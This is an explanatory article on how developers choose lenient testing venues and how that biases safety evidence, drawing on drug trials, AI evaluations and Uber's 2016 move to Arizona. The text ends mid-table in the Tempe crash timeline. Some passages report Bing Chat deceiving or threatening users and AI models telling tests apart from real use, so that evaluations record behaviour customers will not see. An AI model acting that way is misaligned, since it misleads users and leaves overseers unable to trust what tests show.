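# Jurisdiction shopping for lenient testing rules and its effect on AI safety evidence

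## What jurisdiction shopping is and how a test becomes evidence

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to test a product or seek approval for it because the rules there suit the developer. It occurs with drugs, driverless cars, delivery drones, financial products and, more recently, AI models. Countries and states differ in how much permission a developer needs before a test, what it must measure, and whom it must tell. A developer that chooses among these rules therefore also partly chooses what other people will later know about its product.

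Most regulators, insurers, customers and outside researchers never see a developer's safety tests. What can they conclude from the results if the developer picked the rules it tested under?

A *venue* is the set of rules a test runs under. These may be the rules of a country, a state or a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited scheme, familiar from finance, in which selected firms test under supervision, often with some rules waived. They may also depend on the stage of development, since the law often treats a product still inside the company differently from one on sale. A venue is *lenient* if it requires less permission, measurement or reporting than another the developer could have used. *Safety evidence* means the test results, incident records and operating data people use to judge how likely a system is to cause harm.

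### Shopping for rules and moving for other reasons

Legal scholars usually treat the subject as part of regulatory arbitrage. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), law professor Elizabeth Pollman uses that term for any arrangement of a business that exploits gaps or differences between laws, including tax shelters. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use a narrower concept, evasion, in which a company moves an activity to a jurisdiction with lighter rules and still hopes to supply customers in the country it left. In their example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could plead fair use under copyright law, and readers in Europe could still use the service. Jurisdiction shopping for tests follows the same pattern, except that the company exports safety evidence along with the product.

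Many tests move for reasons unrelated to rules, as is well documented for drug trials. *Representation from India in multinational, interventional, phase 2 or 3 trials* lists five reasons why trials spread from the United States and Western Europe to Eastern Europe, Russia and Asia: lower costs, tougher American regulation, patients who had not yet received treatment, faster enrolment, and the prospect of selling the drug in the new country later. Of these, only moving to avoid tougher American regulation is jurisdiction shopping. Kermanimojarad (2020), in *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?*, argues that the difficulty of finding patients at home drives the movement more than earlier work on costs had recognised. That argument rests on a review of published articles, so it applies to the general pattern and cannot show why a particular company moved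 a particular trial.

A company's motives for choosing a jurisdiction are often hard to separate. *Industry-sponsored clinical research outside high-income countries* lists among the causes both complex regulation in rich countries, which can slow trials down, and lower prices in Russia, Argentina or China, which may be half the American or Western European level. According to *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials*, companies could finish phase 3 trials, the large late-stage ones, up to six or seven months earlier in low-cost countries. Presumably plentiful patients saved some of that time and quicker paperwork saved some, but an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed. Pollman explains that a company that chooses a jurisdiction for one law also has to accept its other laws, taxes, workforce and investors. Facebook once managed the data of 1.5 billion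 users from Ireland to benefit from low corporate taxes, then moved that work to its American headquarters, where privacy law was less strict.

A rough way to tell shopping from relocation is to ask whether the developer would have gone to the same place if the rules there had matched those at home. The evidence is usually in the company's private files, but much of what an outsider needs to know doesn't depend on the motive. A trial moved abroad to find patients may run under the same rules as one moved to avoid a regulator, and those rules determine what the company has to record. Motive still matters somewhat, because a developer that expects bad results has more reason than others to look for a place where few people will see them. Formal models of venue choice describe this incentive precisely.

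Strict rules do not always drive developers away. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because governments can extend their rules abroad. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, can apply to a provider in any country if its system affects the EU market. But digital products are easier to move than others, according to the same article, because there is no large factory for a government to seize and the service reaches customers over the internet.

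### Frontier models, evaluations and system cards

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Definitions differ on the cutoff. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds California's threshold. A cutoff based on capability keeps up better as the technology changes, but someone, often the developer, has to test the model to know whether it qualifies.

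*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* roughly as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects, before or after release. A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic, for example, built and tested Claude Sonnet 5 and wrote its system card. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes evaluations from before the model's release and rates its alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. System cards and the shorter "model cards" have no standard format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face and found 947 different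 section names, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels.

For AI, the lenient venue may be the company's own offices. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have models more capable than the ones they sell. Using such a model inside the company that built it is called *internal deployment*. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to third parties, so it can first deploy the model internally without publishing one.

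### From test to evidence in six steps

Six steps separate a developer's decision to test from an outsider's reliance on the result, and information can be lost at any of them.

1. The developer chooses a venue. To test an unapproved drug on people in the United States, a company files an Investigational New Drug application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has 30 days to review the plan for safety. A trial that takes place entirely abroad needs no such filing. The loss: the FDA may not know that some early-phase trials exist, as the health department's own watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, found in *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010).

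2. The product gets its *exposure*, meaning the amount and kind of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or prescriptions handled. The kind matters as much as the amount: a driverless car with a million miles in a desert city has no record on ice. The space shuttle Challenger illustrates a loss from too small an amount. It had nine successful launches behind it, a record that, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the fatal tenth.

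3. Someone measures what happens, and has to decide what to count. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer that looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the change.

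4. The developer reports to a regulator, if it has to. A *disclosure duty* is a legal obligation either to give test data to a regulator or to publish it, and a developer may well owe one without the other. Here a loss can occur between two regulators: a foreign agency that inspects a trial site and finds problems has no obligation to tell the FDA, as the HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out.

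5. The results become public, or they do not. SB 53 obliges large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The same law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The state learns something that outside researchers do not.

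6. Somebody uses the result elsewhere. This raises the question of *transfer*, whether a result from one place or condition holds in another, and it often involves a *recognition rule*, which settles when one authority will accept evidence produced under another's rules. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, gives the AI version. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge a European evaluation from a summary that specified the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. Without that information, the regulator has to commission the work again.

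Evidence lost at an early step cannot be recovered later, since a company cannot publish what it never measured. A loss near the end can also damage the next round of testing. According to Christoph, incident reports show where earlier evaluations fell short, so a regulator that receives no reports has little basis for improving the tests.

Lenient and strict venues may differ less in practice than on paper. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that, for drugs and biological products approved in fiscal year 2008, the FDA had inspected only 1.9 percent of domestic trial sites and 0.7 percent of foreign ones.

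### Evidence that is uncollected, unshared or unrepresentative

Evidence is *uncollected* when nobody made the measurement. The test may have been too short for a slow harm to appear, or the rules may not have required anyone to log near misses. Some harms are also hard to count. Casper and colleagues write that developers can fairly easily find a language model's openly hostile statements about a social group and train them away, while subtler associations in its word choice persist after that training. Uncollected evidence can only be obtained through another test, and if the product has changed in the meantime, the information about the earlier version is lost.

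*Unshared* evidence is evidence that someone holds but has not released. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that occasionally deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused them. Even a precise-looking claim can rest on unshared evidence. Suppose a developer announces that a training method cut toxic outputs by 80 percent. To check this, an outsider would need the testing pipeline and the reward model (the component that scored outputs during training), which developers almost never release, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some things private, including security, but these reasons apply much less to a confidential report to a regulator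 than to publication.

*Unrepresentative* evidence is disclosed and may be accurate, but it describes conditions unlike the ones that matter. *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports the view of Murray Lumpkin, then an FDA deputy commissioner, that sponsors of foreign drug trials must make the case that their data predict how useful the product will be to American patients, who may have different underlying illnesses, medicines and diets. A 1998 international standard sets out when a "bridging study", an additional study for the new population, can help close the gap. With AI, unlike drugs, the product itself may respond to being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so even a test under realistic conditions may record behaviour that customers will not see.

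These faults need different remedies, which is the main reason to distinguish them. A disclosure duty can bring out unshared evidence, sometimes years later, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected. It helps with unrepresentative evidence only to the extent that readers learn the test conditions and can discount the result. The faults can look alike from outside. An empty incident record may mean that the product is safe, that nobody counted incidents, that the company didn't share the count, or that the test was too gentle to cause any. A lenient jurisdiction makes it harder to confirm that the product is safe. A strict one doesn't guarantee useful evidence either, because a permit that confines a vehicle to a closed track may produce complete, public records that reveal little about how it performs in traffic.

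### The case for permissive testing

Some evidence exists only because someone allowed the test. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A ban on such use until the safety evidence was complete would have prevented the study that revealed the problem.

Testing in several places can also be better science than testing in one. *Clinical Trials Have Gone Global* points out that companies need trial sites in different regions to make sure a product is safe and works the same way across ethnic groups. It also reports a widely held view that regulation, or more exactly how people interpret and apply it, is a major cause of the rising cost and length of trials. If that is right, some of what a developer avoids by moving is paperwork that protected nobody. Differences between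 countries' rules also make it easier to learn whether a rule works, and Bengio and colleagues list less regulatory experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination.

Host countries gain as well. *Bridging the clinical trial gap in Saudi Arabia* lists early access to treatments that patients might otherwise wait years for, experience for local doctors, and money, citing the 1.3 billion dollars that clinical trials generated in Poland in 2019. These gains are a good reason to welcome tests, but they also tempt host countries to ask too few questions of the companies that bring them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which AI developers pick whichever national sandbox in the EU looks least stringent. This is a prediction based on how firms have behaved under other rules, not a record of what AI developers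 have done so far.

All of these arguments support leniency about permission, but they give much less support to leniency about measurement or reporting. A government that lets a test begin sooner may gain evidence it could not otherwise have had, but if it also drops the duty to count incidents and hand over the data, it gives up the evidence that justified the permission. Utah has tried to combine lenient permission with measurement. Its AI Learning Laboratory, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes, can ease the rules for a company's pilot under an agreement with the state, and part of its purpose is to assess the technology and its risks. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive.

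Reporting takes work, and a jurisdiction that requires too much of it may lose the test to one that requires none. How much a jurisdiction can require depends on what the developer needs from it. A car company needs public roads, which gives the government that owns them some leverage, but an AI company can run many of its tests on its own computers.

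## How the choice of venue biases safety estimates

Simple arithmetic shows how far unrepresentative evidence can mislead, even when every result is accurate. Suppose a product causes harm at a rate *r* in a particular venue. Call that venue's share of all testing *w* and its share of the intended use *m*. Adding up over all venues gives:

- measured rate = Σ w·r
- rate that matters = Σ m·r
- bias = Σ (w − m)·r

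The bias is zero if the developer divides its testing across jurisdictions in the same proportions as customers will use the product, or if the product is equally dangerous everywhere.

A hypothetical driverless car crashes once per million miles on easy roads and four times per million on hard ones. The company does 90 percent of its test driving on easy roads, but its customers will split their driving evenly between the two. The crash rate in testing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per million miles, while the rate for customers will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The test figure is about half the rate customers will experience, even though the company has concealed nothing.

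The bias can also work against a company. If the hard roads are in the only state that publishes crash data, the public sees a rate of 4.0. The company can then fairly complain that the stricter state makes its cars look worse than they are, and it has a reason to move its testing other than hiding bad results.

An outsider who has the miles and crashes for each venue can correct the estimate by weighting each venue's rate by *m* instead of *w*. But if the company never drove on snow, there is no snow rate to reweight. Counting rules can also bias the estimate. If the easy-road state requires companies to report only half of their crashes, testing shows 0.85 crashes per million miles, and reweighting raises this to 2.25, still short of 2.5. Outsiders also don't always know beforehand which differences between venues matter, as researchers learned from a heart-failure trial whose results in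 Russia and Georgia diverged from those in the Americas.

### What a clean record can rule out

Sometimes a developer reports no harm in *n* trials. If each trial carries the same independent chance *p* of harm, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximate 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, *n* harmless trials would occur less than 5 percent of the time. So 300 harmless trials rule out rates above about 1 percent at that confidence level, but they are compatible with a rate of 0.5 percent.

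The split of miles between venues also matters. Suppose the car company has driven one million miles, 100,000 of them on hard roads. If it crashes four times per million miles on hard roads, there is a 67 percent chance that it has had no crash there yet. A crash-free record over those 100,000 miles rules out only rates above 30 per million, and more driving on easy roads does not lower that limit. The company would need 750,000 crash-free miles on hard roads to lower it to 4 per million.

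The rule also depends on the trials being independent. A thousand rewordings of one dangerous question reveal much less about a chatbot than a thousand different questions would. If the developer changes the product partway through testing, the earlier trials describe the old version.

### What a pass is worth

Outsiders often learn only that a product passed, not the rates or counts. To see how much that should reassure them, imagine 2,000 AI systems, half of them safe. Of the safe systems, 90 percent pass a strict test and 95 percent pass a lenient one. Of the unsafe systems, 20 percent pass the strict test and 70 percent pass the lenient one. Assume also that the two results are independent within each group.

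| What the outsider knows | Safe systems that fit | Unsafe systems that fit | Chance the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed the strict test | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| It passed the lenient test | 950 | 700 | 58% |
| Its developer tried both and reports only "passed" | 995 | 760 | 57% |
| It failed the strict test and passed the lenient one | 95 | 560 | 15% |

Before any test, the system had a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a lenient pass raises that only a little. The announcement is slightly weaker evidence if the developer can try both tests and report whichever one the system passes, because 76 percent of unsafe systems will pass at least one. Leaving out the failure hides much more information, because an outsider who learned of it would lower the estimate from 57 percent to 15 percent.

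The share of unsafe AI systems that would pass a real evaluation is usually unknown, so an outsider can't do this calculation precisely. The independence assumption is also generous, because a second pass adds less evidence than it seems to if both tests overlook the same kind of fault.

### When silence should count against a firm

According to a well-known argument, firms can't gain by hiding bad results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets it out. The firm with the best result publishes it. Everyone then infers that a silent firm doesn't have the best result, so the firm with the second-best result publishes too, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to each remaining firm in turn, until only the worst has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in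 1981. If it held for safety tests, outsiders could treat every missing result as a failure, and a disclosure duty would add little.

The argument requires outsiders to know that the firm has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One answer, which later theorists built on, is that a firm often can't prove that it has no information. Outsiders then can't distinguish a firm that is withholding bad news from one that never looked.

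In the approval example, suppose half of all developers take only the lenient test, regardless of whether their systems are safe. The other half take both tests and mention the strict one only if they pass it. An outsider who sees only a lenient pass can't tell whether the developer skipped the strict test or failed it, so the estimated chance that the system is safe is 45 percent. This uncertainty benefits a developer that failed the strict test, because disclosing the failure would lower the estimate to 15 percent. It hurts a developer that never took the strict test, because the estimate would be 58 percent if outsiders knew that.

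Because AI companies can test in private, Dye's case fits them better than Grossman's and Milgrom's. Even when outsiders know that a test took place, they may infer too little from a missing result. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. People reading about the safety of a new AI model rarely get such feedback.

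Disclosure may also be expensive. It can help competitors or invite a lawsuit, and a firm with moderately good results may decide that publishing isn't worth it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat Dye's problem as an extreme version of this one, in which disclosure costs either nothing or infinitely much and only the firm knows which. They also show that, contrary to a common belief, a cost of disclosure doesn't always stop unravelling. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that all firms may disclose despite the cost. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that costs were high on average and varied a good deal between firms, and that managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news. In practice, therefore, outsiders can't tell from silence whether a developer is withholding a test for security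 reasons or hiding a failure.

The date of a result matters too. In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), firms that must date their evidence release bad news only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of their current state. An AI company could easily do the same by publishing a frank account of a model's failure after replacing that model.

One remedy is to announce each test publicly before anyone knows the result. Readers could then again learn something from an unreported result. But *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) gives a reason for caution. In its model, a sender decides what evidence to gather, at a cost, and then whether to pay for certification. The receiver never benefits from being able to observe the gathering, and a sender who is observed sometimes gathers nothing informative. This objection applies to voluntary tests, but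 it is much weaker where the law requires the test itself.

Penalties for withholding information can also backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must compensate buyers if they later discover that the seller hid an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, makes the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses no estimate. Fines paid to the state might not have this effect.

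### Why a weak applicant may need a tough certifier

Developers with doubtful products may not always choose the most lenient venue. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) predicts nearly the opposite behavior in one important class of cases, where the owner of an idea, such as a proposed technical standard, picks a certifier to persuade potential users.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) restate the model in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. A user who adopts the product gets a benefit of *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the attractiveness that everyone can see, *b* is hidden quality that neither the users nor the owner knows, and *c* is whatever the owner concedes to users, such as a free licence. The owner first chooses a certifier and a concession. The certifier then learns *b* and decides whether to endorse the product, and users adopt it if they expect a benefit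 of at least zero. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the owner's profit. One that gives it a lot of weight will endorse some products that are bad for users, and users know this.

In a simplified version without concessions, hidden quality is spread evenly between −1 and +1. Users will adopt a product with a visible attractiveness of −0.25 only if an endorsement implies an average hidden quality of at least 0.25. A fairly friendly certifier that endorses every product with hidden quality above −0.5 is just strict enough, since the 
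products it endorses average 0.25. The owner then has a 75 percent chance of success. For a weaker product, with a visible attractiveness of −0.75, the same certifier's endorsement would persuade nobody. Its owner needs a certifier that endorses only products with hidden quality above 0.5, and so faces a 75 percent chance of rejection.

So the owner of an attractive product can choose a friendly certifier and make few concessions, while the owner of a weak one needs a credible certifier and has to concede more. Chiao and his co-authors extend the model to disclosure and find that it works much like a concession, in that owners of less attractive technologies are more likely to agree to it. If something similar holds for AI, the companies with the most admired products may be under the least commercial pressure to publish their tests.

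Chiao and colleagues looked for these patterns in a database of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. Organisations friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing organisations. The theory predicts this because the pattern can reverse when there are only a few certifiers, as a friendly certifier may then have to demand large concessions to make its endorsements believable. The evidence is limited because the researchers found organisations by following one list to the next, could include only those that had survived, and had to use the maturity of a technical field as a stand-in for how attractive its standards were.

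Lerner and Tirole's result depends on features that safety venues often lack. Users in their model know how strict each certifier is and can refuse the product. A pedestrian can't refuse to share the road with a driverless car, and a permit gives the company access to that road whether or not it persuades anyone. The model also assumes that the owner knows no more about the product's hidden quality than users do, so it leaves out the reason a developer has to avoid a rigorous test after seeing worrying results in private. Their argument is strongest for an AI company selling to a hospital or a bank that understands evaluations and can decline to buy.

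Certifiers may also have their own reasons to hide failures. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains why a certifier might not name the applicants it turned down. Applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Secrecy also strengthens the top certifier's market position by making a lower-tier certificate look more suspicious, since its holder may have failed elsewhere. In the approval example, that suspicion lowers the honest developer's figure to 45 percent.

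### When selected results help the reader

A developer can also stay in one venue and choose among its own results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of its models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The variant that scores highest will usually be worse than its score suggests, because luck helped put it first.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that such selection does not always hurt the reader. It compares a reader who sees *n* random observations with one who sees the highest *n* out of a larger number *k*, and who knows *k* and allows for it. Each observation is the truth plus random noise. Whether selection hurts the reader depends on the shape of the noise distribution, in particular on how often extreme values occur.

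With normal noise, selection helps. The best of two draws is too high on average, but a reader who knows there were two can subtract the excess, and the result varies about 17 percent less than a single draw. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the result varies about 12 percent more, so selection hurts. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, falls between the two. Taking the best of *k* draws from it shifts the curve upward without changing its shape, so a reader who knows *k* loses nothing.

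The paper also gives a practical argument for tolerating some selection. A researcher who is allowed to pick the best results has more reason to gather many, which can leave the reader better off than a strict rule would. Selection can even help a reader who doesn't suspect it, if that reader was strongly inclined to reject products. Such a reader turns down many good products, and inflated results may correct more errors than they create.

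These are real exceptions to a sound general suspicion, but they offer little reassurance about safety tests. The benefit under normal noise depends on whether the reader allows for *k*, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about *k* tends to do harm. A developer that tests privately doesn't have to reveal *k*. Their main results also assume that every observation comes from the same source, but a developer that changes venue changes the source. Much safety evidence also consists of yes-or-no outcomes, such as crash or no crash, which fall outside the conditions under which they show that selection helps.

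Selection makes the rule of three particularly unreliable. If a system causes harm in 1 percent of trials, a single run of 300 trials has about a 5 percent chance of showing no harm. A developer that makes ten such runs has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one with no harm. If it publishes only that run, readers who apply the rule correctly will conclude, with unjustified confidence, that the harm rate is below 1 percent.

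### How AI firms respond to weak or uneven rules

The choice of rules also affects how much firms spend on product safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each pays for the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or for both.

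In a simple case of their formulas, the revenue and cost parameters all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the regulator requires 0.49 units in the final product and places the duty only on the adapting company, the model builder stops spending on safety because it knows the adapter must make up the difference. Total safety falls to 0.49. The builder's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the adapter's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing. The loss of safety is small in this example, but the paper proves that some weak rule on the adapter will reduce safety however the two companies divide the revenue, so long as each gets a share.

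Rules on both companies work much better. If the builder must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. They could not have reached this outcome by promising it to each other, because the adapter would gain by cutting back once the builder had paid for its part.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring when several competing firms adapt a provider's AI model and accidents cost those firms money. In this setting, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment, whether the regulator imposes it on the provider or on the adapting firms. A standard that is too strict can still cut profits so far that firms decline to use the model or its provider leaves the market. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs,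 competition and bargaining. Whether a weak standard backfires therefore depends on modelling choices that nobody has yet tested against the behaviour of AI companies.

Both models also leave out most of the problems with evidence. Laufer and his co-authors assume strict penalties for non-compliance, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement through a well-designed audit, so in both models the regulator can tell how safe a product is. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and treats the competing firms as alike.

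A firm in either model also cannot move its testing elsewhere, so it must comply or give up the business. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which uses language models as players in a game between users, developers and regulators, acknowledges that real companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but leaves competition between regulators to future work. If relocating costs a firm less than closing down, rules milder than those that drive Tsoy's provider out of the market could make it move. Governments could agree on common rules to prevent this, but Lancieri and colleagues expect governments' differing interests to hinder agreement.

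## Uber's test cars move from California to Arizona

In December 2016, after a dispute over a testing permit, Uber moved its self-driving test cars from California to Arizona, which required almost nothing of them. Fifteen months later, one of its cars killed a pedestrian there. Federal investigators then obtained the car's data and many of Uber's internal records, so outsiders can assess how much the choice of state contributed to the death and to the public's ignorance of the risk.

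### The dispute over a permit

Uber began testing in San Francisco in mid-December 2016 without the permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required. Twenty other companies were already testing under that permit, according to *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016). Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars could not drive continuously by themselves, although it advertised them as self-driving. After a week of negotiation, the DMV said it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars. It said it had issued the registrations by mistake because nobody had marked the cars as test vehicles. It invited Uber to apply for the permit, but Uber declined. The next day the cars left for Arizona. The state's governor, Doug Ducey, who said "California may not want you, but we do," had been courting Uber on Twitter.

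Uber's legal argument was another way to choose which rules applied to its tests. The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and from Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, at least for a time. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the state's annual testing reports exclude anything below Level 3. If the DMV had accepted Uber's description of its cars, the company could have stayed in San Francisco and reported nothing. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), later placed the intended system at Level 4.

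The motive for the move is better documented than usual because New York Times reporters obtained a company document explaining why the Phoenix area had become Uber's main testing ground. Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a video summary of their article, quotes the reasons as "favorable regulatory environment, favorable weather conditions". Insurance Journal also mentions the many technology workers in the suburb of Chandler and the dry weather, which helps because snow can confuse a car's sensors. Uber might have expanded in Arizona eventually under any rules, but the cars left a day after California acted, so the permit dispute almost certainly determined the timing.

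### What each state required

When Uber moved, California and Arizona differed on nearly every rule for testing with a person in the car. The table draws on the NTSB and Insurance Journal, and takes the crash-report deadline from *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations.

| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Required, after the DMV reviewed an application | None |
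| Main conditions | Trained operators who monitor the car, earlier tests in controlled conditions, no paying passengers | Someone, inside or outside the car, who can direct it if necessary |
| Crash reports | Within 10 days, for any collision causing damage, injury or death | No special reports |
| Disengagement reports | Annual, with miles driven | None |
| Publication | The DMV released both kinds of report | No test reports to release |

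Test cars in Arizona still had to obey ordinary law, including the accident-reporting rules that apply to every driver, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*. On March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the fatal crash, Ducey issued a new executive order requiring companies that tested with nobody in the car to send the state a written statement that the vehicle met a few basic requirements. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber did not have to send one because it always had an operator in the car.

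Companies seem to have responded to the difference in rules. By March 2018 Arizona had more than 600 automated test vehicles and California about 365, according to Insurance Journal. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, had nearly halved its California test miles in 2017. Insurance Journal suggests that firms may have been avoiding California's public reports. Waymo's cut is weak evidence for this, because the company was also preparing to open a taxi service in Chandler, Arizona.

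### What a disengagement count measures

A disengagement is when automated driving ends during a test. California required companies to count disengagements that happened because the technology failed or the safety driver needed to take control (California DMV, 2019). For cars with nobody inside, the California Code of Regulations required a report when the system had to be switched off for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Companies usually quote miles per disengagement, the distance driven in automated mode divided by the count.

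Disengagement counts depend heavily on who decides whether a driver "needed" to take over. A nervous operator who brakes early for a cyclist may have prevented a collision or interrupted a car that was about to stop anyway. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber separately recorded the miles between all interventions, between interventions that avoided possible harm, and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

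The intervention counts published for 2018 are hard to compare. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of self-driving tests, reports that Uber declared 70,165 interventions in 26,899 California miles, or 2.6 per mile. Waymo (2019) gives its own rate for the year as one per 11,017 miles. By these figures, Uber's cars needed help nearly 29,000 times as often. Waymo's cars were surely better, but much of a gap that large must come from differences in what each company chose to count. Consumer Watchdog gives a different rate for Waymo, one per 16,447 miles, probably because the group counted only the 76 times a test driver took control.

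Uber's figures for the two states also differ. In March 2018 the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to 12News's summary of New York Times reporting. In California it reported an intervention about every 0.4 miles. Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash and did not resume until December, so it must have driven those California miles before the crash too. Harder streets may explain some of the difference, but a different definition of an intervention seems likely to explain more.

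The measure also improves on easy routes, as the crash rate did in the earlier driverless-car example. A company that moves its testing from downtown streets to wide suburban roads will usually report fewer disengagements per mile, even if its software hasn't changed. Differences in route difficulty also distort comparisons between companies. When Uber's early figures leaked, Morris (2017) pointed out in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* that many of Uber's test miles had been on difficult streets in Pittsburgh.

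A company can lower its disengagement count by making its tests more dangerous. The NTSB repeats a criticism that a developer could do this by letting the system keep driving in situations where it would previously have handed over control. A more cautious developer, whose system disengages whenever a backup fails, would look worse. The DMV warned that it did not intend the reports for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology. But journalists had few other numbers to compare, and Waymo presented a 50 percent drop in its disengagement rate as progress.

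California has now dropped its old disengagement measure. Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, companies testing with a driver report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that many disengagements were precautionary or routine. The companies had made the same argument and opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. Companies must also report miles driven and sudden hard braking every month, and for driverless tests they must report cars that become immobilised. The new duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect.

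These are better measures, but they still depend on a company's judgement of what went wrong. A system can work as designed and still fail to handle an ordinary street. Uber's car reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the fatal crash.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo SUV was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe at about 45 miles per hour. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct what its software did.

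| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
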